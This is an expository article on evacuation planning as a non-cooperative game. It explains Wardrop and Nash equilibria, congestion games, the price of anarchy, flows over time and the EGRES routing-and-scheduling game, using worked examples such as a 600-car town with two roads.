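# Evacuation as a non-cooperative game: choosing routes, shelters and departure times under limited capacity

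## Evacuees as players who share limited capacity

An evacuation moves people away from a danger, such as a hurricane, a wildfire or a building fire, to safety. Before Hurricane Ian reached Florida in 2022, the authorities ordered about 2.5 million people to leave, as Islam, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Scalable Game-theoretic Approach to Urban Evacuation Routing and Scheduling*. A road, a corridor or a door admits only so many people a minute. When more arrive than can get in, the rest wait, so the time one household needs depends on which roads other households take and when they set out.

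Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on everyone's choices. A game is non-cooperative when the participants cannot make binding agreements and each acts in their own interest. An evacuation fits this description fairly well, even with an emergency manager in charge. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) assumes that the manager can recommend a route to every resident but cannot enforce it. People who distrust the advice or prefer their usual road drive the way they always do. Many of these usual routes lead into the same few corridors, so the jam the manager wanted to prevent can still form.

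### Players, choices and costs

The players of an evacuation game can be single people, cars or whole neighbourhoods. Islam and colleagues treat each place of origin as one player, who picks a route and a departure timetable for everyone living there. In the fullest version of the game, a player's strategy consists of a route, a destination and a departure time, but many models let players choose only one of these and fix the others. Each player tries to minimise the time from the start of the evacuation until they reach safety.

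A road has a capacity *ν*, the number of vehicles that can enter it per minute, and a transit time *τ*, the number of minutes needed to drive it when there is no queue. *On the Price of Anarchy for flows over time* (Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk, 2019) uses these to calculate travel time. A driver who joins a queue of *z* cars reaches the far end of the road after *z*/*ν* + *τ* minutes. Each minute, the queue grows by the number of cars that arrive minus the capacity, and it shrinks when arrivals drop below capacity. Cars enter the road in the order in which they joined the queue.

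A shelter's capacity is its number of places. A road can take more cars every minute, but a place in a shelter is no longer available once someone takes it. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* does not model full destinations, and notes that doing so would require tracking the places remaining.

Players harm one another by using up capacity. If a road can take 20 cars a minute and already has a queue, one more car delays every car behind it by three seconds until the queue clears. With 400 cars behind it, the total delay is 20 minutes. Economists call this kind of effect an externality. The driver causes the delay but does not bear it, and in the model takes no account of it. On a single road, a car delays only the cars behind it.

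### Nash equilibrium, user equilibrium and system optimum

A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but not necessarily good, since all the players might gain if several of them changed their choices together.

The traffic version is older than most of the game theory now applied to it. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop asked how a given flow of traffic would divide itself among several routes between the same two points, for example after a new road opens. Under one of his two criteria, journey times are equal on all routes in use, and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. This is Wardrop's first principle, and traffic engineers call the result a user equilibrium. He thought it likely in practice because he assumed that traffic would "settle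 down" until no driver could shorten their journey by changing route. He knew that drivers also care about road conditions and comfort, but left these out because he saw no easy way to allow for them.

Under Wardrop's other criterion, the average journey time is minimal. This is a system optimum, meaning the routes and departure times a planner would choose to optimize a stated collective measure. His measure was the vehicle-hours spent on the journey, and a planner using another measure may arrive at a different optimum.

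The two criteria disagree because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. Let a route carry *q* cars an hour, each taking time *t*(*q*), so that the drivers together spend *q*·*t*(*q*). If slightly more traffic joins, this total rises at the rate *t* + *q*·*t*′(*q*), where *t* is the newcomer's own journey time and *q*·*t*′(*q*) is the extra delay to everybody already on the route. Drivers compare routes by *t* alone and spread out until it is equal on all the routes in use. To minimise the total time over all routes, *t* + *q*·*t*′(*q*) has to be equal on those in use instead. In a made-up example with three routes, Wardrop plotted the average journey time under both criteria and judged the advantage of the planned division "not very great". He did not try to find out how large the advantage could become.

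Wardrop's basic model assumes a very large number of drivers, each of whose decisions has only an infinitesimal effect on the others (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010, *Wardrop Equilibria*). Drivers in this non-atomic model can therefore compare routes by their current travel times. In an atomic model, each driver's choice affects traffic, so a driver considering another road has to add the delay they would cause there.

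For a large city, the distinction between individual players and a continuous flow often matters little. Correa and Stier-Moses cite a proof by Haurie and Marcotte that the Nash equilibria of a network game with finitely many players approach Wardrop's equilibrium as the number of players grows. The distinction matters more in a building with a few dozen occupants, or where one player stands for a whole neighbourhood. Schmand, Schürenberg and Strehler (2025), in *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO*, also question the continuous model for road traffic, since cars take up space and cannot be split. Treating cars as indivisible complicates the theory. Atomic games usually have several equilibria, and the modeller needs a rule for which car goes first when two reach a road at the same moment. An equilibrium among indivisible cars may also stop being one when the same traffic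 is modelled as a continuous flow.

### Congestion games and why they have an equilibrium

A game does not necessarily have a Nash equilibrium, and its players could keep reacting to each other forever. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal showed that this cannot happen in a large class of games, now called congestion games. In these games, each player picks from a set of resources, such as the stretches of road that make up a route. The delay on a resource depends only on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays on everything they picked.

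Rosenthal's proof rests on a single number attached to each possible set of choices, the potential. To get it, take a road with *n* users and add up the delay it would cause with one user, with two users, and so on up to *n*. Then add the results for all the roads:

Φ = Σ over roads *e* of [ *d*ₑ(1) + *d*ₑ(2) + … + *d*ₑ(*n*ₑ) ]

Here *d*ₑ(*k*) is the delay on road *e* with *k* users, and *n*ₑ is the number of users it has. When a player leaves a road, the sum loses that road's last term, which is the delay the player had there. When the player joins another road, the sum gains a term equal to the delay they will have there. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the player's total delay. Since there are finitely many players and routes, some set of choices has the lowest potential. This set is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could reduce their delay by switching alone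 would lower the potential further. Players could reach an equilibrium by revising their choices one at a time, and only when they gain, because the potential falls at every step and so the revisions must end.

Four drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes with one car, 20 with two, 30 with three and 40 with four. Road B always takes 25. With one car on A and three on B, the potential is 10 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 85. If a second driver moves to A, their journey drops from 25 minutes to 20, and the potential drops by the same five, to 80. A third driver would need 30 minutes on A, so the movement stops with two cars on each road. The drivers' total travel time has risen from 85 minutes to 90, because the second driver saved five minutes but delayed the one already on A by ten. The potential reflects each moving driver's gain but not the delay to others, so the arrangement that minimizes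 it can differ from the planner's choice, which minimizes total travel time.

With a continuum of drivers, the sums become integrals and the argument still holds. Correa and Stier-Moses describe how Beckmann and his co-authors used such an integral to prove that a Wardrop equilibrium always exists. If travel times strictly increase with traffic, the equilibrium flow on each road is also unique.

### What steady traffic leaves out

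In a congestion game, the delay on a road depends on how many players use it, not on when they use it. A car that leaves at six in the evening and one that leaves at midnight would slow each other down as much as if they had left together. Wardrop assumes a constant flow of traffic and gives the journey time on each route as *t* = *b*/(1 − *q*/*p*), where *b* is the journey time without the extra traffic, *q* is the flow of that traffic, and *p* is the flow at which the journey time would become infinite. This formula suits a rush hour that is much the same every day. Correa and Stier-Moses accordingly describe user equilibrium as the steady state that travellers reach after repeatedly adjusting their routes.

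Evacuees seldom get to adjust their choices over repeated trips, since most have not made the same trip under the same conditions before. Evacuation traffic also starts from nothing, grows for some hours and stops. Koch and Skutella, in *Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy for Flows Over Time*, name the restriction to static flows as a main drawback of older routing games, since real flows change with time and take time to travel. Correa and colleagues likewise doubt that urban traffic often settles into a steady state. Both groups instead use a flow over time, which records how much traffic enters each road at each moment. In a Nash flow over time, the corresponding equilibrium, every traveller takes a fastest route given the queues they will meet.

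As Correa and colleagues point out, drivers can't tell from the current state of the roads what queues they "will meet", so they have to predict how long each queue will be when they reach it. This is easy in a town with a single junction but hard across a region.

### Measuring the outcome for everyone

Three measures of the collective result recur in this literature. Completion time is the moment the last evacuee reaches safety. Total evacuation time is the sum of the times each evacuee takes to reach safety, counted from the start of the evacuation; Islam and colleagues use it as their objective. Deadline throughput is the number of evacuees safe by a given moment, which is the natural measure when a storm surge or fire front has a known arrival time.

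The price of anarchy is the factor by which the worst equilibrium is worse than the system optimum on a chosen measure. A price of anarchy of 1 means that selfish choices make the outcome no worse than the optimum. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The two are equal when a game has only one equilibrium. A large gap between them means that the outcome depends heavily on which equilibrium people reach, and an authority that can steer them towards a good one may not have to ask anyone to make a sacrifice.

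The price of anarchy depends heavily on what is measured. Koch and Skutella call the largest ratio of throughput over all deadlines the "evacuation price of anarchy" and distinguish it from the price of anarchy in time. Oosterwijk, Schmand and Schröder (2021), in *Bicriteria Nash Flows over Time*, also compute both, for travellers who must each arrive before a deadline, and get different values even on networks of parallel paths. Suppose 100 people reach safety at minute 10 under a plan, but at minute 12 in equilibrium. The equilibrium's completion time is 1.2 times as long. Measured by the number of people safe at minute 11, the ratio is infinite, because all 100 are safe under the plan and none in equilibrium.

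### Six hundred cars and two roads

A town has 600 cars and two roads to safety. The cars leave at 30 a minute for 20 minutes, and nobody can change their place in the order, so each driver chooses only which road to take. The highway has a capacity of 20 cars a minute and a transit time of 10 minutes. The back road has a capacity of 10 cars a minute and a transit time of 25 minutes.

Suppose first that everyone takes the highway. Thirty cars reach it every minute and 20 get on, so the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. A driver who leaves at minute *m* finds 10*m* cars ahead and waits 10*m*/20, or *m*/2, minutes. The last driver leaves at minute 20, finds 200 cars ahead, waits 10 minutes, drives for 10 and is safe at minute 40. The same driver would have arrived at minute 45 by the back road. The queue peaks at 200 cars, and the back road would become worth taking only if it reached 300, which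 would mean a 15-minute wait for the highway.

The queue cannot exceed 200 cars even when all 600 drivers choose the highway, so the highway is faster for every driver whatever the others do. Everyone taking the highway is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

Wardrop's formula for steady traffic does not help with this case. If his journey times become infinite when flow reaches capacity, the two roads together can carry 30 cars a minute, which is exactly the rate at which cars leave the town. His equations then balance only if the journey time is infinite. But the slowest trip in the equilibrium takes 20 minutes, because the surge ends before the queue can grow any further.

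A planner who wants everyone safe as early as possible can calculate the finishing time from the capacities and driving times of the two roads. By minute *T*, up to 20 × (*T* − 10) cars can reach safety by the highway, which takes 10 minutes to drive, and 10 × (*T* − 25) by the back road, which takes 25. These add up to 600 when *T* is 35, with 500 cars on the highway and 100 on the back road. Real networks require more complex methods. For the first ten minutes, the planner sends 10 of the 30 cars leaving each minute down the back road and the other 20 down the highway, so neither road has a queue. The back-road cars arrive between minutes 25 and 35. From minute 10 on, all cars take the highway, and a queue builds up to 100 cars. The last driver waits 5 minutes, drives for 10 and is safe at minute 35.

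| Measure | Equilibrium | Plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | minute 40 | minute 35 | 1.14 |
| Total evacuation time | 15,000 car-minutes | 14,250 car-minutes | 1.05 |
| Cars safe by minute 25 | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Cars safe by minute 30 | 400 | 450 | 1.13 |
| Cars safe by minute 35 | 500 | 600 | 1.20 |

Because there is only one equilibrium, each ratio in the table is both a price of anarchy and a price of stability, though the throughput ratio depends on the deadline. The equilibrium's throughput falls furthest short of the plan's at a deadline of minute 35. At deadlines of minute 25 or earlier, the two are equal, because no car on the back road could arrive before minute 25. The plan is the best possible at every deadline. Correa and colleagues credit the mathematician Gale with the general result that, for traffic from one origin to one destination, a single pattern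 of flow can be best for all deadlines.

The plan makes only 100 drivers worse off. They leave in the first ten minutes and take 25 minutes to reach safety, although the highway has no queue under the plan and would get them there in 10. Compared with the equilibrium, where they would have met a queue on the highway, they each lose between 10 and 15 minutes, or 1,250 car-minutes in all. The other 500 drivers gain 2,000 car-minutes, most of it going to the 300 who leave last and arrive five minutes earlier than they would in equilibrium.

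The planner stops diverting drivers to the back road at minute 10, again because each car takes up three seconds of highway capacity. If the first back-road driver took the highway instead, that driver would save 15 minutes, but all 500 highway cars would get away three seconds later, a delay of 25 minutes in total. A driver who leaves at minute 10 has only 300 cars behind, so taking the highway would delay the others by 15 minutes in total, the same amount that the driver would save. Diverting anyone later would delay that driver by more than it saved the others.

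A driver assigned to the back road still has no private reason to obey. Switching saves that driver 15 minutes and delays every other driver by at most three seconds. If all 100 of these drivers switch, the last car again reaches safety at minute 40.

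## What a central plan computes and how it differs from the game

A planner who could tell every evacuee which way to go and when to leave would face an optimisation problem instead of a game. In the 1950s, the mathematicians Ford and Fulkerson solved the simplest version, which has one origin and one safe place, and later methods build on their solution.

### Repeating a steady flow

Ford and Fulkerson fixed a deadline *T* and asked how many people can reach safety by then. Skutella (2023), in *An Introduction to Transshipments Over Time*, sets out their method. A route with transit time *τ* delivers nobody before minute *τ*. A steady stream of *x* people a minute along it therefore delivers *x*·(*T* − *τ*) people by the deadline. With several routes, the planner wants to maximise the sum

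Σ over routes *P* of *x*ₚ·(*T* − *τ*ₚ)

while the streams that share a road stay within its capacity. Time has dropped out of this problem, since the planner is only choosing a set of steady streams, and standard methods for static networks solve it quickly. The planner then starts every stream at minute 0 and stops sending people down route *P* at minute *T* − *τ*ₚ, so that the last person on each route arrives exactly at the deadline. The streams fit within the capacities, so no queue forms on any road, and people who cannot leave yet wait at home.

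No timetable, even one whose routes change partway through, can deliver more people than the repeated streams. A counting argument shows this. Suppose each junction *v* is assigned a time *α*ᵥ, with 0 for the origin and *T* for the safe place. Every successful evacuee must at some point enter a road from a junction *v* no earlier than *α*ᵥ and reach the next junction *w* by *α*𝓌. On a road with transit time *τ*, this leaves a window of *α*𝓌 − *τ* − *α*ᵥ minutes for entering, and the number of people who fit into it is at most the road's capacity times its length. Adding up these numbers over all the roads gives a limit that no timetable can exceed. For the right choice of times, the limit equals the number of people the repeated streams deliver.

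An emergency manager more often knows the number of evacuees and wants to find out how soon they can all be safe. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Anshelevich (2010), in *A Stackelberg Strategy for Routing Flow over Time*, describe the usual approach, a binary search. The planner tries a deadline, computes how many people can reach safety by then, and tries a later or an earlier one, halving the range each time. The earliest deadline that everyone can meet gives the quickest flow, the plan with the lowest completion time. For two separate roads, the search reduces to solving the one equation that gave minute 35 for the town with 600 cars.

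### Getting the most people out by every moment

A plan made for one deadline can be a bad plan for an earlier one. Skutella shows this with a small network, described here in cars and minutes. Neighbourhood A is 1 minute from junction V, and neighbourhood B is 3 minutes from junction W. A one-minute road leads from V to W. Exit 1 is 3 minutes from V, and exit 2 is 1 minute from W. Each road can carry 10 cars a minute, and both neighbourhoods have plenty of cars.

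At most 10 cars can be out by minute 4, and all of them must come from A and drive through V and W to exit 2. By minute 6, 40 cars can be out. Repeated streams achieve this only if A uses exit 1 and B uses exit 2. Those routes take 4 minutes each, so no cars are out at minute 4.

A plan that changes over time reaches both numbers. A's cars leave during the first three minutes. Those that leave in the first and third minutes drive through W to exit 2, and those that leave in the second turn off at V towards exit 1. B's cars leave in the first minute and pass W in the gap left by A's diverted cars. Ten cars are out by minute 4, 20 by minute 5 and 40 by minute 6, and no plan gets more cars out by any of these times.

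A plan that is best for all deadlines at once is called an earliest arrival flow. Gale proved that one exists when time runs in discrete steps, and Philpott extended the proof to continuous time. An earliest arrival flow minimizes both total evacuation time and completion time, so a planner does not have to choose between these collective measures. Total evacuation time is lowest because each minute adds one minute for every person who is not yet safe, and the plan keeps the number of safe people as high as possible throughout.

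To find an earliest arrival flow, the planner fills the shortest route first, then repeatedly fills the next shortest with room left. A new route may run backwards along a road already in use, which means the planner diverts some of the traffic it has already assigned there, as with A's cars at V. On some networks the number of steps grows exponentially, and Disser and Skutella showed that the problem is in a certain sense NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for NP-hard problems whose running time stays manageable on every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Faster methods find approximate solutions. With one by Fleischer and Skutella, everyone who should be safe by minute *t* arrives no later than a chosen small percentage after *t*.

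Limited shelter capacity causes a different difficulty. Suppose a school and a church each have room for one family. Family A lives 10 minutes from the school and 20 from the church, while family B lives 20 minutes from the school and an hour from the church. If A goes to the school, one family is safe after 10 minutes, but B needs an hour to reach the church. If A goes to the church, nobody is safe after 10 minutes, but both families are after 20. No plan is best at both times, so the planner has to decide which matters more.

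### Many origins at once

An evacuated region has many origins, each with its own number of people. In a steady network, the planner can merge them into one artificial origin and link it to each real origin by a road whose capacity equals the number of people there. This fails when the plan must account for time, because a road's capacity then limits how many people enter per minute, not how many enter in total. The version with time is called the quickest transshipment problem, and Hoppe and Tardos found the first efficient method for it.

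It rests on a test that Anapolska, van den Boom and colleagues (2025) state in *A Faster Parametric Search for the Integral Quickest Transshipment Problem*. When there is a single safe place of unlimited size, everyone can be safe by time *T* if and only if every group of neighbourhoods could get all its people out by *T* with the roads to itself. Suppose two neighbourhoods of 100 cars each lie 5 minutes from safety and share a bridge that takes 10 cars a minute. The bridge can deliver 150 cars by minute 20, so either neighbourhood could get out by then alone, but the two together need until minute 25.

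Twenty neighbourhoods form more than a million groups, so checking every group is impractical for a whole region. Hoppe and Tardos avoid this by using a form of diminishing returns. Adding a neighbourhood to a large group raises the number of people who can get out by no more than adding it to a smaller group within the large one. Algorithms for functions with this property can find the worst group without checking them all.

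The method is efficient in theory, but Schlöter, Skutella and Tran (2021), in *A Faster Algorithm for Quickest Transshipments via an Extended Discrete Newton Method*, call it and the methods derived from it "hardly practical". Their faster algorithm may split vehicles into fractions. For whole vehicles, Anapolska and colleagues reduced the growth of the running-time bound from the fifteenth power of the number of origins and destinations to the fifth. With ten origins and destinations, that factor falls from 10¹⁵ to 10⁵.

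### A copy of the road network for every minute

Planners who want to add their own conditions often use a time-expanded network. They divide the evacuation into time steps and make a copy of every junction for each step. With one-minute steps, a road that takes three minutes from V to W becomes a set of links, from V at minute 0 to W at minute 3, from V at minute 1 to W at minute 4, and so on, each with the road's capacity. A timetable for the real roads is then an ordinary steady flow on the copied network, so software for static networks can compute it.

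The drawback is the size of the problem. The Virginia Beach network in Islam and colleagues' 2024 work has 3,522 junctions and 7,003 road segments. Modelling eight hours in two-minute steps expands it to 801,000 junctions and 1.5 million links, and half-minute steps expand it to 3.7 million and 6.8 million. A commercial solver needed 28 minutes to process the two-minute version and found no workable plan within two hours for the one-minute version. Earlier studies kept the size down by using five-minute steps and networks of about 300 junctions, but driving most city blocks takes less than five minutes.

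### Why one way out of each junction makes planning hard

The solver's routes also had to be confluent, a condition that emergency managers like. Once two confluent routes meet, they stay together to the end. Golin, Khodabande and Qin compare this to a building where each junction has one sign pointing to the way out (*Non-approximability and Polylogarithmic Approximations of the Single-Sink Unsplittable and Confluent Dynamic Flow*, 2017). Drivers do not hesitate at forks, and officials can enforce the routes by blocking the other roads.

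The condition rules out splitting traffic at a junction, which the fast methods depend on. In Skutella's network, the best plan sends A's cars two different ways at V, and a single sign cannot do that. The road chosen at one junction now commits everyone upstream, so the planner cannot improve one part of the map without affecting others. Golin and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a completion time within a factor of order log *n* of the best on every network of one-way roads with *n* junctions, unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. If the roads form a tree, the problem is easy, because there is only one way to go.

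Islam, Chen and colleagues prove the same limit for average evacuation time in *Simulation-Assisted Optimization for Large-Scale Evacuation Planning with Congestion-Dependent Delays* (2022). They also show that finding the best plan remains NP-hard on street grids with exits along the edge, a layout that many city neighbourhoods resemble.

These results concern the worst networks, and planners can still look for good plans on a particular one. For Harris County in Texas, with about 1.5 million households, the method in the same 2022 work starts with a short route from each origin to a safe place and the best timetable for those routes. It then repeatedly fixes a random share of the routes and has a solver improve the rest. Given the same computing time, it produced a completion time 20.7% better than the previous leading method's.

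### A recent model with shelters and uncertain numbers

Kim, Bodur and colleagues (2026), in *Evacuation Planning for Disaster Preparedness*, plan for an uncertain number of evacuees. Their planner chooses which shelters to open, where to store relief supplies and which routes to assign so that the plan performs well in the worst case. They test the model on a standard network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions, 76 road segments, 16 origins and 8 possible shelters. The number of evacuees at each origin may differ from the forecast by up to 30%. The problem is NP-hard even when the number of evacuees is known.

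In the comparison case, evacuees choose among the same acceptable routes themselves. Central assignment cut the worst-case evacuation time by 36% to 79%, depending on the number of shelters and the supplies. This is weak evidence about selfish drivers, though, because the evacuees choose by a formula that ignores traffic and is barely sensitive to route length. If lengths are in kilometres, a 10-kilometre route attracts 50.4% of the people and a 12-kilometre alternative the other 49.6%. The planner is thus compared with people who choose almost at random, whereas drivers in a Nash equilibrium would at least avoid the jams. The model also adds up all the traffic on a road regardless of when it arrives, so it cannot show what staggered departures would gain.

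### Plan and game compared

The planner optimises a single objective for everybody, while each player in the game cares only about their own arrival. The plan can depend heavily on what that objective includes. Kim and colleagues weigh evacuation time against the number of people left without relief supplies. Raising the weight on evacuation time from 0 to 0.01 cut the worst-case evacuation time by about 95% and increased the shortage of supplies by less than 1%.

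A central planner and a player in the game both need information that is hard to get. The planner must know how many people will leave from each place and how fast traffic will move. In a 2022 study of Harris County, Islam and colleagues first assumed that congestion does not affect driving times. When they simulated the traffic, their estimated completion time was off by 76%. The error fell to 6% after they took the driving times from the simulation. A player in the game has to foresee the queues, whereas an evacuee who follows a plan needs only their own instructions.

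Under a plan, unlike in an equilibrium, some people could usually gain by disobeying, like the drivers sent down the back road in the 600-car town. How much they could gain depends on what happens to a car that takes a full road. In the 2024 game of Islam and colleagues, a neighbourhood that overfills a road gets the worst possible result, so it can gain only by using room that others have left free. Taking that room slows nobody else down, so any such gain would also reduce the total evacuation time. The plan with the lowest total time therefore leaves no such gain available, which makes it an equilibrium too. This argument fails if a car can join a queue and delay the cars behind it.

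Some evacuees lose time in both the game and the central plan, but in the game the delay falls on whoever is at the back of the queue, while a planner decides who waits. Hammerl, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks with Stochastic Demand*, find that delay is lowest when households near the exits leave first, because their cars clear the network soonest. They think people would see this as fair, but a family far from the exit may disagree. Kim and colleagues limit what the planner may demand by ruling out any route that is more than 20% longer than the shortest one to the same shelter, or longer than every acceptable route to another open shelter.

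An equilibrium can be easier to compute than the best plan. Islam and colleagues let neighbourhoods choose their routes and timetables one after another, under the same rule of confluent routes. With half-minute steps, their 2024 algorithm took 27 minutes for Virginia Beach and 37 for Harris County, where the solver had found no plan in two hours. However, the equilibrium that the algorithm finds is not necessarily a good one.

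### What each is good for

The quickest flow gives the minimum time needed to get everyone out, whether or not people follow the plan. If a fire will arrive sooner than that, better advice cannot save everyone, and the authorities need more capacity, fewer cars or an earlier start. The plan describes what people do only where someone controls their movement, for instance police who hold cars back at checkpoints.

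The same calculation shows where capacity runs out. The 2023 Lahaina fire in Hawaii killed 102 people on a peninsula with a single two-lane highway. Lu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated the evacuation in *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling for Wildfire Evacuation* and found that better routes helped only until the roads were gridlocked. After that, the number of exit lanes limited how fast people could leave. Reversing one southbound lane, to make three northbound, achieved nearly all the possible improvement. Drivers in their model adjust at each junction to let as many cars through as possible. This is closer to a planner's rule than to a Nash equilibrium, so real drivers may do worse.

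Describing an evacuation as a game requires few assumptions about people's motives. They want to get out soon, and they take a faster way when they can find one. They need not obey officials or be willing to wait for strangers. The game is therefore a better starting point than the plan wherever officials can only advise, although it requires assuming that evacuees have a good deal of foresight.

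The game also helps with decisions that officials control, such as which shelters to open. Of twelve earlier planning models that Kim and colleagues list, four let evacuees choose their routes by user equilibrium after the planner has chosen the shelters. A shelter that looks ideal when drivers follow their assigned routes can be a poor choice if they all take the same road, and a planner who assumes they will follow those routes would not discover this before the evacuation.

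## A game of routes and departure schedules with fixed road limits

When roads have fixed limits, the best evacuation plan can be an equilibrium. Islam, Chen, Marathe, Mortveit, Swarup and Vullikanti showed this with a game in which players choose both a route and a departure time. *Strategic Routing and Scheduling for Evacuations* (Islam, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the first version the Evacuation Planning Game (EPG). The second version, from their work with the Virginia Beach network, has slightly different rules, and they renamed it the Evacuation Game: Routing and Scheduling (EGRES). In both, the penalty for exceeding a road's limit is so large that no sensible player would do it, so queues never form.

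### The rules

The map consists of junctions and one-way roads. Each road has a capacity, counted in vehicles per time step, and a constant transit time. Some junctions are origins with a known number of households, each with one vehicle. Others are safe places with unlimited room.

Each origin is a player that chooses a single route to a safe place for all its households and a timetable for how many leave at each step. A household's evacuation time is the step at which it leaves plus the transit times along the route, and the player tries to minimize the total over its households.

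A player gets a penalty, far larger than any such sum, if some road on its route takes in more vehicles than its capacity at any step, or if one of its households arrives after a final time limit. The penalty for an overloaded road applies to every player whose route includes that road, even if the player's households drove along it hours before the overload.

EPG also requires routes to be confluent, and a player whose route is not confluent with another player's gets the same penalty. EGRES does not include confluence in the definition of the game, although Islam and colleagues require it when they compute equilibria.

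### Two households and one shared road

Islam and colleagues work through an example with two origins of one household each, a single safe place and a junction on the way there. Every road can take only one vehicle per time step. Household 0 can drive straight to safety or go through the junction, while household 1 has to go through the junction. All three routes take two steps. The table gives the evacuation times of household 0 and household 1, in that order. It omits the outcomes in which household 0 waits longer than the rows show.

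| Household 0 | Household 1 leaves at step 0 | Household 1 leaves at step 1 | Household 1 leaves at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the junction at step 0 | penalty for both | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Through the junction at step 1 | 3 and 2 | penalty for both | 3 and 4 |
| Straight to safety at step 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |

The lowest total is 4, with household 0 on its own road and both households leaving at once. This is an equilibrium, since neither can reach safety in fewer than two steps. In a second equilibrium, household 0 goes through the junction at step 0, and household 1 waits one step because leaving at the same time would overload the last road. The total is then 5, and neither household can do better by changing only its own plan. The price of anarchy in this example is therefore 5/4, and the price of stability is 1.

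The worse equilibrium depends on a tie. Household 0 takes two steps whether or not it leaves the shared road free for household 1, so it has no reason of its own to prefer either choice. A road sign could be enough to make it leave the road free.

### Why the best plan is an equilibrium

The existence proof starts from the outcome with the lowest total cost and shows that no player would want to deviate from it. Such an outcome exists because the numbers of loop-free routes, time steps and vehicles are finite, so there are finitely many outcomes to compare.

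The lowest-cost outcome must also be free of penalties, which requires at least one workable outcome to exist. Islam and colleagues guarantee one by setting a very long time limit. If the origins empty one after another, one vehicle per step, and each starts only when the previous origin's vehicles have all arrived, then no road takes in more than one vehicle per step. Everyone is safe by step *nτ* + *M* − 1, where *n* is the number of junctions, *τ* the sum of all transit times on the map and *M* the number of households. On the Virginia Beach network with two-minute steps, this limit comes to more than 90 years, since each of the 7,003 roads takes at least one step. In their experiments, they set the limit at eight hours. The proof still holds as long as one workable timetable fits into that time.

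No player can gain by switching away from the lowest-cost outcome. A player can only gain by using capacity that others have left free, so any gain would bring the total cost below its minimum, which is impossible. The argument needs constant transit times, because otherwise the switch could change when other players arrive.

The optimum is therefore always an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1 in every instance of the game. A switch that benefits the player making it also lowers the total cost from any other outcome. The total cost can therefore serve as the potential, unlike in Rosenthal's congestion games. Players who improve their choices one at a time must eventually reach an equilibrium, though this may take an enormous number of moves.

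The result holds for total evacuation time, because the players' costs sum to it, but not for completion time. Suppose a single player chooses one route for ten households at the same origin. The narrow route takes 1 step to drive and admits one vehicle per step, so the households arrive at steps 1 to 10, for a total of 55. The wide route takes 7 steps and admits all ten at once, for a total of 70. The player prefers the narrow route because its total is lower, and finishes at step 10. A planner who wants everyone out as early as possible picks the wide route and finishes at step 7. The player's choice is the only equilibrium, and it takes 43% longer than the plan.

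### The town with 600 cars under fixed limits

In the town with 600 cars, the plan was not an equilibrium when drivers could join a queue. It is an equilibrium under the EGRES rules, where each car is a separate player that can leave at any time but cannot enter a full road.

The planner fills the highway's 20 places a minute from minute 0 to minute 25, and the back road's 10 places a minute from minute 0 to minute 10. Highway drivers wait at home until their turn instead of in a queue. The first drivers on the back road arrive at minute 25. They would rather enter the highway at minute 0 and arrive at minute 10, but 20 other cars have that minute's places. The first free place on the highway is at minute 25, and a driver who takes it reaches safety at minute 35. Every back-road driver arrives by then, so nobody gains by switching.

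The drivers are just as selfish as before, but a place on the highway now belongs to whoever has it in the timetable.

### Which moves a fixed limit allows

Whether a fixed limit has this effect depends on what a player may do when a road is full, or when taking a free place would leave no room for someone else further on.

Like the roads in EGRES, trains have fixed travel times and a fixed number of places. *Computing User Equilibria for Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Hard Vehicle Capacities* (Harks, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a passenger may board any train with room at that stop. Passengers already on board keep their places, even if people waiting further down the line can't get on. One passenger can therefore gain by making another worse off, so the argument showing that the optimum is an equilibrium no longer holds.

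In one of their examples, two groups of passengers want to travel from station *s* to station *t*, and each of three trains has room for one group. The first train goes through station *v* and reaches *t* after 5 time units. The second starts at *v*, stops at *s* and reaches *t* after 4. The third is very slow. In the best plan, one group stays on the first train and the other boards the second at *s*, for a total of 9. But the group on the first train can change at *v*, ride back through *s* on the second train and arrive one unit earlier. The second train is then full when it reaches *s*, and the other group has to take the slow one. This is the only equilibrium, and its total time grows without limit as the third train gets slower, so the price of stability is unbounded.

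On real timetables, the loss was much smaller. For the Hamburg S-Bahn and the Swiss long-distance network, Harks and colleagues computed equilibria with average travel times at most 3.3% and 7.4% above the optimum, respectively, and less than 1% above it at normal demand. These passengers have fixed starting times. If they can also choose when to travel, an equilibrium may not exist. In Harks and colleagues' example, one group can keep another off a train only by making a longer trip than it needs to, but once the other group has gone elsewhere, the first group prefers the short trip.

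EGRES avoids this because a vehicle that would overload any road on its route receives the penalty itself, so every road must have room when the vehicle reaches it.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) had already studied similar questions for steady traffic in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*. In their model, each road slows down as it fills and can carry only a fixed amount of traffic. A traffic pattern is an equilibrium if no driver has a faster route with spare room on every road. These equilibria can differ greatly in total travel time because drivers who get a place on a road first may shut out the rest, whereas without limits all equilibria have the same total travel time.

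Their worst case is a network with two narrow roads and a link between them. Half of the drivers can take one narrow road and half the other, each combining it with a wide road. Every trip then takes, say, 15 minutes. But if half of the drivers use the link to take both narrow roads, they need only 10 minutes and fill both roads, so the others have to take a bypass. If the bypass takes five hours, the average trip takes 155 minutes instead of 15. The ratio between these averages grows without limit as the bypass gets longer.

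The best equilibrium is much better. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses prove that it is as close to the optimum as it would be without limits. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, its total travel time is at most 4/3 of the optimum. If travel times do not depend on traffic, the bound is 1, so the best equilibrium is optimal, as in EGRES, where roads also have fixed limits and constant travel times.

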